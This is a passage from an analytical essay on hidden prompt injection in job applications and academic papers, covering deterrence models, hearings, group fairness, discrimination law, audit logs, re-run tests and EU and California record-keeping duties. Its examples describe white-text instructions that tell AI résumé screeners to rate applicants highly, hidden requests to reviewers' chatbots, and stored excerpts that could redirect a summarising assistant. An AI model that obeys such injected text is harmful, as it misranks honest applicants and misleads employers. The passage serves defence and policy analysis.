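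Hardt and colleagues consider secret screening a fragile defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, although they accept that some cases may require secrecy. If an employer keeps its check for hidden text secret, applicants also have no reason to fear detection. An employer can announce that it compares résumés with their extracted text without publishing the detector's thresholds.

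Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits and penalties to this kind of game. In one of their examples, a rejected loan applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by overstating their assets, at a cost of 0.2. If caught, the applicant loses 2, which combines the lost loan and a penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, cheating costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant cheats. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. In general, their model predicts that cheating stops when:

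detection rate × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating

In this example the gain is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. Auditing beyond that point deters nobody else, so it has no benefit if audits sometimes flag honest people. With enough auditing, qualified people stop applying.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, frequent detection with a mild penalty deters applicants from cheating as effectively as rare detection with a severe one, but severe penalties do more harm to people who are wrongly accused. A firm that does not bear this harm prefers the highest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible. A planner who counts the harm chooses more detection and a milder penalty. If the gains from cheating grow, the planner increases detection rather than the penalty.

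The first description fits a recruiter who happens to notice white text and rejects the applicant at once, since almost all the harm from a mistake falls on others. The usual reason for relying on severe punishment is that detection is expensive, but this reason is weak for hidden text because the cascade detector costs about a hundredth of a cent per file. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. If applicants respond the same way, an employer would do better to check every résumé than to threaten a lifetime ban.

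Competition for a fixed number of places makes the incentives harder to predict. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) compares a threshold, where everyone above a certain score succeeds, with a contest for the top k places. Good audit policies are simple to find for the threshold but much harder to find for the contest. A shortlist is a contest, so an applicant's chance of success depends on how many others tamper, and a and b in the calculation above would change with that number.

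There is little evidence that deterrence works in hiring. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share of flagged résumés fell after 2024 because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice, but they did not test this. Applicants could equally have switched to ways of hiding text that the detector misses, or begun using chatbots to work the same keywords into visible text.

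### Deciding first and judging conduct separately

An organisation can also remove the injected text, decide on the rest of the document, and deal with the submitter's conduct separately, as the Brazilian labour court did when it ruled on a worker's petition and fined his lawyers. The injected text then does not affect the decision, and the organisation can give the submitter a hearing before imposing a penalty.

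A hearing weakens deterrence somewhat, because some people who tampered deliberately will blame a template and escape. If h is the probability that the organisation penalises someone whose hidden text it has detected, the penalty must satisfy:

F ≥ (1 − d) × (b − a) / (d × h)

If half of those responsible avoid the penalty by explaining away the injection, the penalty has to double to deter as strongly. For the weak applicant, at a detection rate of 90%, the ban would have to cover about four applications instead of two. That is a small increase to accept so that innocent people can explain themselves. At low detection rates, the penalty needed is already unrealistic, so doubling it makes no practical difference.

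A separate penalty also avoids the main weakness of exclusion as a deterrent, which is that exclusion takes away only the chance an applicant had, so weak applicants lose less. The organisation can set the same penalty for weak and strong applicants, reduce it for someone who was careless, and drop it for someone who was deceived.

Holding a hearing for every flagged applicant would be too much work for employers, since most applicants will not get the job anyway. An employer could talk only to those whose résumés reach the shortlist after the flagged text is removed. If it shortlisted 5% of applicants, and flagged applicants were typical of the rest, about 44 of the 878 people with flagged résumés would need a conversation, which could be part of the interview. But applicants with little chance of being shortlisted honestly would then risk nothing by injecting instructions. To deter them,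 an employer could send every flagged applicant the excerpt, ask for an explanation, and record a temporary ban only if the answer was unconvincing. The message would have to be neutral, since roughly one recipient in six would have done nothing wrong.

Hiding instructions in a job application is relevant to the hiring decision for some jobs, such as compliance work, and much less so for others, such as driving a forklift. People Matters describes an application for a legal and compliance post at InnoCaption, a captioning technology company. The company's chief executive found about 1,500 characters of white text directing AI systems to classify the applicant as highly qualified. A person who would deceive an employer in this way is a poor choice for a job that involves enforcing rules. The employer could reasonably reject the application on that ground after establishing that the applicant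 knew about the text.

### Notice and shared blame

People can weigh a penalty only if they know about it. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviews an anonymous author whose paper a major conference rejected over a hidden prompt. The conference called it "scientific misconduct", although its policies did not explicitly forbid hidden prompts. The author had copied the idea from a social media post and learned it was a problem only when the paper was rejected.

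A conference does not need a separate rule for every form of dishonesty, and an author who hides a request from reviewers in white text can hardly claim to be acting openly. Still, the lack of a rule is a good reason for a lighter penalty. Rejecting that paper could not have deterred its author, who did not know the risk, though it may have warned others. Returning it for correction and announcing a rule for the next deadline would have kept the injected text out of the review just as well.

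The author added the prompt without consulting the co-authors. They accepted it after the rejection, but this did not make them responsible for a choice they had no chance to prevent. A rule that penalises all authors is easier to defend if the conference requires every author to confirm before submission that the file has no hidden text, and gives them a tool to check.

The author defended the prompt by comparing it to hot sauce in a packed lunch that a colleague keeps stealing, since nothing happens unless someone breaks the rules. But hot sauce only punishes the thief, while a hidden request for praise rewards the author at the expense of other authors competing for the same places. An instruction to refuse the review would have been much closer to hot sauce. The author told Mamano that such an instruction might have avoided rejection, but that a reviewer who noticed it could easily work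 around it.

The grievance behind the defence is more persuasive. The author believed a chatbot had written an earlier negative review of their work, and said the editors did not assign another reviewer. Mamano concludes that authors, reviewers and editors share the blame. That seems right if it explains how the practice arose, but one party's fault does not excuse another's. A conference can reject a manipulated review, discipline the reviewer who delegated it to a chatbot, and penalise the author who tried to exploit this. If it punishes only authors, they will reasonably see hidden prompts as their only protection.

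To give clear notice, a conference also has to state which hidden text it allows. Mamano reports that ICML accepts hidden prompts intended to detect reviewers' use of language models, but such prompts could still fall under the conference's written definition of prompt injection. An author who read only the definition could avoid using a permitted detection prompt, while one who had only heard of the exception could interpret it too broadly and include a hidden request for praise.

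### Differences between groups

Screening can also be unfair if it flags some groups more often than others. Zhang and colleagues compared flag rates by education, experience, seniority and region. The table gives some of their figures.

| Applicants | Flagged in the matching product | Flagged in the tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% | 1.14% |
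| Doctorate | 0.56% (7 résumés) | 0.57% (5 résumés) |
| More than 20 years' experience | about 0.8% | about 0.8% |

In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia and 1.23% from Europe, against 1.01% from North America. By experience, the rate was highest for people with 15 to 20 years, at 1.40% (48 flagged résumés). Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates in both collections, and managers had the lowest. The researchers left out groups with fewer than five flagged résumés, including applicants from Africa, South America and Oceania.

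Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the matching product, the seven flagged résumés from applicants with doctorates were 0.56% of that group, which implies about 1,250 applicants. A 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%, which includes the rate for people with bachelor's degrees. The similar figure in the second collection makes a real difference more likely, but it is based on only five résumés.

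Even if one group's résumés really are flagged more often, that group may not tamper more often. All the rates come from the Hybrid Cascade Detector, and the hand checks estimated its precision overall, not for each group. The detector wrongly flags about 0.18% of untampered résumés on average. The gap in flag rates between master's and bachelor's degrees is 0.19 percentage points in both collections, so a modest difference in innocent hidden text could explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure early in a career and the high stakes of executive jobs may lead people to tamper, but their data cannot distinguish this from a difference in how people at these stages produce their résumés.

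Judging by the ordinary sources of hidden text, the people at greater risk of a false flag might include those who rely on accessible documents, those who have to scan a paper certificate, and perhaps those who use free conversion software, if it leaves more watermark fragments than a professional editor. The study did not measure disability or income, so it could not have found these effects.

Zhang and colleagues warn employers against using the group rates to prejudge applicants, but say the findings can help decide where to use detection resources. Even this seems unwise, because checking résumés from Asia more closely than those from North America would falsely flag more Asian applicants, when the rates differ by about three résumés in 1,000. The cheap detector can check everyone for almost nothing, so an employer gains very little by choosing whom to check.

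### Discrimination law

In the United States, an employer can be liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for a selection practice that disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Selection practices include screening steps that exclude applicants. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

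The measured differences would only weakly support such a claim. A long-standing rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer excluded every flagged résumé, 98.71% of applicants from Asia and 98.99% of those from North America would pass this step, a ratio of 0.997. Region is also only a rough substitute for national origin.

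Disability law could matter more. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, with a similar defence for criteria that are job-related and necessary. If an employer rejected a blind applicant because of hidden image descriptions in a résumé, the applicant could base a complaint on that one exclusion, without showing a difference between groups. The employer would struggle to explain why the job required a résumé without image descriptions. It could have avoided the exclusion by stripping the descriptions and considering the visible résumé.

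In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, the employment lawyer Kevin Kim advises employers to test their screening tools regularly for biased or manipulated results and to ask vendors what bias tests they run. He considers meaningful human review the most important safeguard against both bias and manipulation. A useful test of hidden-text screening would include untampered scans, accessible documents and files from common conversion programs, and would report a separate false-positive rate for each. A test that only compared men with women, or one region with another, could miss a detector's failures on accessible documents.

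### Applicants and opaque automation

Some recruiters mostly blame employers. Deepali Vyas, who has placed senior executives for more than 25 years, argues that automated filters reject good candidates along with bad ones, particularly people with unusual careers. According to Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026), she thinks if a hiring process cannot tell a great candidate from a well-prompted one, "the problem is not the candidates". Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that many candidates see recruitment as a "black box", which encourages them to experiment.

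On this view, an applicant who hides keywords may only be correcting a machine's mistake. The hypothetical payroll administrator who listed Workday in white type knew how to use that program. If an employer's software kept rejecting her, nobody would tell her why, and no person would read her résumé unless its score improved.

But hidden text helps people whether or not the software has misjudged them. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, injected text promoted candidates whom all three human reviewers had rejected. The people who lose places as a result are mostly other applicants, who face the same opaque system and did not create it. The payroll administrator also has an honest remedy, which is to write "Workday" in visible text.

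Vyas's argument is much stronger as a criticism of exclusion. An employer that lets unexplained software reject applicants, and also rejects those who try to influence it, makes applicants bear all the risk of its system. If it wants to penalise tampering, it should at least publish the main criteria, say that it checks for hidden text, and give applicants a way to reach a person when the software gets something wrong.

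Employers could make screening less opaque by showing applicants the extracted text when they upload a résumé. An applicant could correct a misread date, add a missing skill in visible type, or discover that a template contained an instruction to a chatbot. The page should not show the detector's verdict, because applicants could then keep adjusting a hidden line until it passed. Applicants who had confirmed the text would also find it harder to claim later that they had not known about a hidden instruction.

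## Keeping records that allow a decision to be checked

An employer can explain a rejection only if it can reconstruct what its software read and did. Every way of handling injected text destroys some of that evidence unless the employer saves it.

When a pipeline excludes a résumé, the model never scores it, so nobody can say whether the applicant would have reached the shortlist. If the pipeline also deletes the file, nobody can check whether it was flagged correctly. With the faster of Zhang and colleagues' detectors, about one exclusion in seven would be a mistake, and an employer that had deleted the files could not find out which ones.

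If a system silently strips text from an application, the model scores a shorter version than the PDF that the applicant and the recruiter have. That version may no longer exist. A recruiter who compares the score with the PDF might think the model missed a certificate that the stripping had deleted.

If the injected text is left in a résumé but the pipeline discards the extracted text after scoring, the employer has only a PDF that looks clean. When a résumé is quarantined, the reviewer's reasons are lost unless the reviewer writes them down. Unfinished checks also need their own log entry, because in a log that lists only flags, a résumé whose check timed out looks the same as one that passed.

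### The record, field by field

The table shows an invented record for the hypothetical payroll administrator whose résumé had an instruction and a list of programs in white type. Her employer strips hidden text and shortlists applicants who score at least 80.

| Field | What it allows someone to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original file and hash | What the applicant submitted | PDF received 14 September 2026, 09:12; hash begins 9f2c41 |
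| Extracted text | What the model would have read without screening | 4,310 characters; extraction software version 3.2 |
| Page image | What a person would have seen | Two pages; foot of page 1 looks blank |
| Detector version and result | Whether the check gives the same result again | Version 2.1; colour distance 0, threshold 15; both excerpts labelled as manipulation |
| Removed text and position | Whether each deletion was right | Characters 1,904–1,991, instruction to give the highest score; characters 1,993–2,017, list of four programs |
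| Version the model read | What the score refers to | 4,195 characters; hash begins 70be18 |
| Model, prompt and settings | Whether the score is repeatable | Dated model version; prompt version 7; temperature 0.2 |
| Output | The result itself | 73 out of 100; not shortlisted |
| Action | Which rule the employer applied | Stripped; no penalty |
| Reviewer | Who could have changed the outcome | Named recruiter; viewed the page and both excerpts on 15 September; confirmed both deletions |
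| Notice | What the applicant knew | Email of 16 September with both excerpts and an address for replies |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so anyone who later receives the file can compare its hash with the stored one to confirm that it is the file the employer processed. This works only if the people who can edit the file can't also edit the stored hash. It works even after the employer has deleted the file, because the applicant can produce her own copy.

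The positions refer to the original text, since deleting one excerpt shifts everything after it. They also provide a simple test of completeness. The two excerpts have 88 and 25 characters, and the stripping removed two line breaks with them:

4,310 − 88 − 25 − 2 = 4,195

If the lengths did not agree, the pipeline would have changed something that it did not record.

A provider can update a model without telling its customers, so Boos proposes storing, for every review, the exact prompt, the model's build, its settings (including temperature, which controls how random the answers are) and the time. His journal would run open models on its own machines, so it could keep old versions of a model as well as their names.

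In his design, the system encrypts the original manuscript to protect the author's anonymity and unlocks it for the editor only after the editor approves publication. The editor therefore can't compare a rejected manuscript with its cleaned version, although rejected authors have the most reason to complain. An auditor with separate access could make the comparison without telling the editor who wrote the paper.

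The reviewer field should record more than a name. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Its list of evidence includes the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where difficult cases are sent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI decide together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. If an entry contained only the word "confirmed", an auditor could not tell whether the recruiter had looked at the page or clicked through 200 flags in ten minutes.

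### Keeping stored injected text inert

A reviewer must be able to read the removed text to judge whether the deletion was right, but another model may read it too. Suppose an HR manager asks a chatbot to summarise the month's flagged résumés. If the log contains the hidden instruction word for word, the chatbot receives the text that screening kept away from the scoring model. The chatbot may also have access to email or personnel files, so following the instruction could do more damage than a wrong score.

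Complaints carry the same risk, since an applicant who contests a decision may quote the excerpt. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* describes a related danger, in which a document submitted to a workplace investigation contains an instruction for the AI to ignore contradictory evidence. It advises employers who find an injection to stop the affected workflow and preserve the evidence and logs.

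To prevent a model that reads the main log from following the injected instruction, the employer can log only a description and a position, as in the example, and store the excerpt in an encrypted file that search tools and AI assistants cannot open. Encoding the text as unfamiliar characters gives much weaker protection, because many models can decode common formats. A screenshot does not help against a model that reads images. Free-text fields need the same care. For example, the explanation that the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer returns with each excerpt could quote the instruction.

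An auditor may still want a model to sort thousands of old excerpts. That model should have no access to other systems, and its answers should go only to the auditor.

### How much to keep

A complete record can contain several versions of the same résumé. This conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that organisations should hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

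The employer can avoid most of the duplication by keeping the original file and the exact software versions. It can then recreate the extracted text and page images on request and check them against stored hashes. Once the time for contesting the decision has passed, it can delete the file and keep the hashes for longer. A hash attached to a named applicant is still personal data, but it reveals far less than a résumé.

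Boos would store prompts permanently. Each prompt includes the anonymised manuscript, so the journal would keep the text of every rejected paper indefinitely. That seems hard to justify when a prompt template, a hash and a file with a deletion date would serve the same purpose for as long as an author could reasonably appeal.

Employers also need to keep unflagged files long enough to audit them. They can draw a random sample soon after a vacancy closes, check it, and delete the other files on the normal schedule.

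### The re-run test

The record lets an employer repeat the scoring of the original and the stripped version, as it would when redoing a decision, and calculate the effect of the injected text:

effect = average score of original − average score of stripped version

Suppose five runs of the payroll administrator's original résumé give 84, 86, 83, 87 and 85, and five runs of the stripped version give 72, 75, 71, 74 and 73. The averages are 85 and 73, so the hidden text raised the average score by 12 points. It would have changed the outcome, because every score for the original is above the cut-off of 80 and every score for the stripped version is below it.

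Because scores vary between runs, the result needs a margin of error. With n runs of each version and standard deviations s₁ and s₂:

margin = t × √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

For a 95% margin, t is about 2.3 with five runs of each version and falls towards 2 as the number of runs grows. Both standard deviations here are about 1.6, so the margin is 2.3 points and the effect is between about 10 and 14 points.

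Comparing a single run of each version could be badly misleading. If scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same unaltered résumé would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time. Measuring the effect to within 1 point would take about 70 runs of each version. That precision is only worthwhile when the applicant is close to the cut-off.

Removing text might change a score slightly, whatever the text said. A third version, which replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length, would show how much of the effect comes from length alone. The employer can also remove the instruction and the list of programs separately to see which affected the score.

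Model updates cause a different problem, which more runs cannot solve. Suppose the old model gave the original document 85, and its replacement gives the original 62 and the stripped version 60. Comparing the old score of 85 with the new score of 60 would suggest that the instruction added 25 points, but most of that difference arises because the new model is stricter. Running both versions on the new model removes that error and gives an effect of 2 points. However, the new model may resist the instruction better than the old one did, so this result does not show that the old model's decision was sound.

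The test is therefore best run soon after a file is flagged, while the same model is still available. Alternating between the two versions also helps, because an unannounced change to the model halfway through then affects both equally.

The test is just as useful after a false positive. If stripping removed a legitimate image description and the two averages hardly differ, the mistake probably did the applicant no harm. If they differ enough to affect the shortlist, the employer can redo the decision.

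### Looking for misses in the files that passed

Records of flagged files can reveal false positives, but to find misses, someone has to check files that screening passed. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both their detectors had passed, but that sample is too small to rule out a large number of misses.

If a share m of the passed files were tampered, the probability of finding none in n random checks would be about (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest share still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence satisfies:

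(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

For 100 checks, m is about 3%, or about 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés. The detectors found only about 720 tampered résumés, so they could have missed more than twice as many as they found. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with a larger clean sample.

| Files checked, none tampered | Highest compatible share tampered | Number among 61,151 | Lowest compatible recall of the two detectors together |
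|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,800 | 29% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 610 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 180 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 60 | 92% |

These are worst cases, not estimates. If one of the 3,000 checks found a tampered résumé, the highest share of tampered résumés compatible with the results would rise to about 0.16%.

At five minutes per file, 3,000 checks would take 250 hours. An employer could spread them over a year at about 60 a week, but the combined results would be of little use if the detector or the common ways of hiding text changed during that year.

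The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every injection. If they noticed only 80%, each upper limit would be a quarter higher. An employer can measure the share they notice by adding test files with known hidden text to the review queue. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers searched for extracted text that was absent from the page, so they would not have flagged an instruction in ordinary black type. Their sample also does not cover the 21,248 résumés without valid results from both detectors.

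Random checks estimate how much screening misses, but they are an inefficient way to find the injections that worked. To look for those, an employer can check every shortlisted résumé. If it shortlisted 5% of the 61,151 applicants, that would take about 3,060 checks, roughly the same effort as the large random sample. These checks would catch any recognisable injection that had helped an applicant onto the shortlist, while the decision was still easy to change.

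### Comparing flags between groups

Auditors comparing groups need each group's false-positive rate as well as its flag rate. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the job functions with the highest flag rates included arts and design, and media and communication, although the samples were small. People in these fields might tamper more often, or they might use more decorative text in the background colour. Checking each group's flagged files by hand would help distinguish between these explanations.

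The employer does not have to classify every applicant. To compare industries and job functions, Zhang and colleagues classified all the flagged résumés but only 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones from each collection, then weighted the sample to estimate the size of each group.

Small differences between groups are still hard to detect. The Hybrid Cascade Detector's false-positive rate was about 0.18%. If one group's rate were twice that, an audit would need about 13,000 untampered résumés from each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Processing them would cost less than $3 in model fees, and only about 70 would need a human check. But few employers receive that many applications, so the companies that sell screening tools are much better placed to do this audit.

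Comparing people by disability or ethnicity requires sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, extends permission to process such data for detecting bias to organisations that use high-risk systems. They may do so only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. Testing the detector on types of file, such as accessible PDFs, does not require sensitive data.

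### Legal duties to keep records and explain decisions

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, including filtering job applications, helping judges research facts and law, and examining visa applications. It does not list academic peer review. The July amendment postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The table shows the legal position for hiring in October 2026.

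| Provision | Start date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 | The system must be able to log events automatically |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 19 | 2 December 2027 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 | The employer assigns competent overseers, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and tells applicants that it uses the system |
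| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but disputable | The employer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 | The organisation gives people access to their data and information about automated decisions, and lets them contest such decisions |
| California Civil Rights Council rules | 1 October 2025 | The employer keeps applications and automated-decision data for four years |

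Some hiring tools may be exempt from the AI Act's duties even after December 2027. For high-risk systems already on the market by then, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards, under Article 111 as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

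*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include some of the input data and identify the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for hiring systems and does not mention excluded or altered inputs. A log of scores and times might therefore satisfy a lenient reading even if it omitted every deletion. A stricter reading seems better, because nobody can monitor a system without knowing what input it received.

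*Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) also requires an employer that controls the input data to ensure the data is relevant to the system's purpose. An employer could cite this duty to defend removing a hidden instruction. If the removal method also deleted an applicant's certificate, she could cite the same duty to challenge it.

If a detector drops a résumé before the model scores it, the recruiter who oversees the ranking has no output to override. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require a person to see every exclusion, but effective oversight would need at least a list of the excluded files and a way to restore them.

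**Explanation under the AI Act.** The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Sozialministerium (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the same date before the amendment. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

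Where the right to an explanation applies, it covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It is unclear whether this includes an exclusion by a separate detector. A detector that removes applications is arguably filtering them, which is a listed use, but a simple rule about font size may not count as AI. An employer that strips text from an application must still explain the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify whether the deleted text is one of those elements, but it should be if it contained the evidence for one of the job's criteria.

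Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Automatically excluding a job application probably falls under this article, since the GDPR's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The article does not apply if a recruiter seriously reviews the flag before deciding.

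Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15 entitled her to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests.

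The ruling has fairly clear implications for altered documents, although it did not concern them. An explanation of an automatic exclusion would have to describe the screening, because the scoring model played no part. If a document was scored after stripping, the explanation would have to refer to the text that the model read. The re-run test provides the kind of comparison the court had in mind, since it shows how removing the text changes the result.

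AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues in a published analysis that the GDPR's right makes Article 86 less important. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In hiring, its main use may be for decisions that a recruiter makes with the help of a score, because the recruiter's involvement can take those decisions outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

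The California Civil Rights Council's regulations require employers to keep automated-decision data, including a system's inputs and outputs. An employer that removes text from a résumé would therefore need to keep the application it received and, on a natural reading, the version the model scored. The regulations do not specifically mention removed text. They exclude tools such as spam filters and anti-malware software, provided these do not make employment decisions. A detector that only cleans files might fit that exclusion, but one that automatically rejects applicants would not.

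An employer that hires in both California and the EU has to reconcile California's requirement to keep records for four years with the GDPR's limits on retention. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs where the two conflict, but California's rule has no such exception. The simplest solution is to set a separate deletion date for each application according to the law that governs it, instead of keeping all European résumés for four years.
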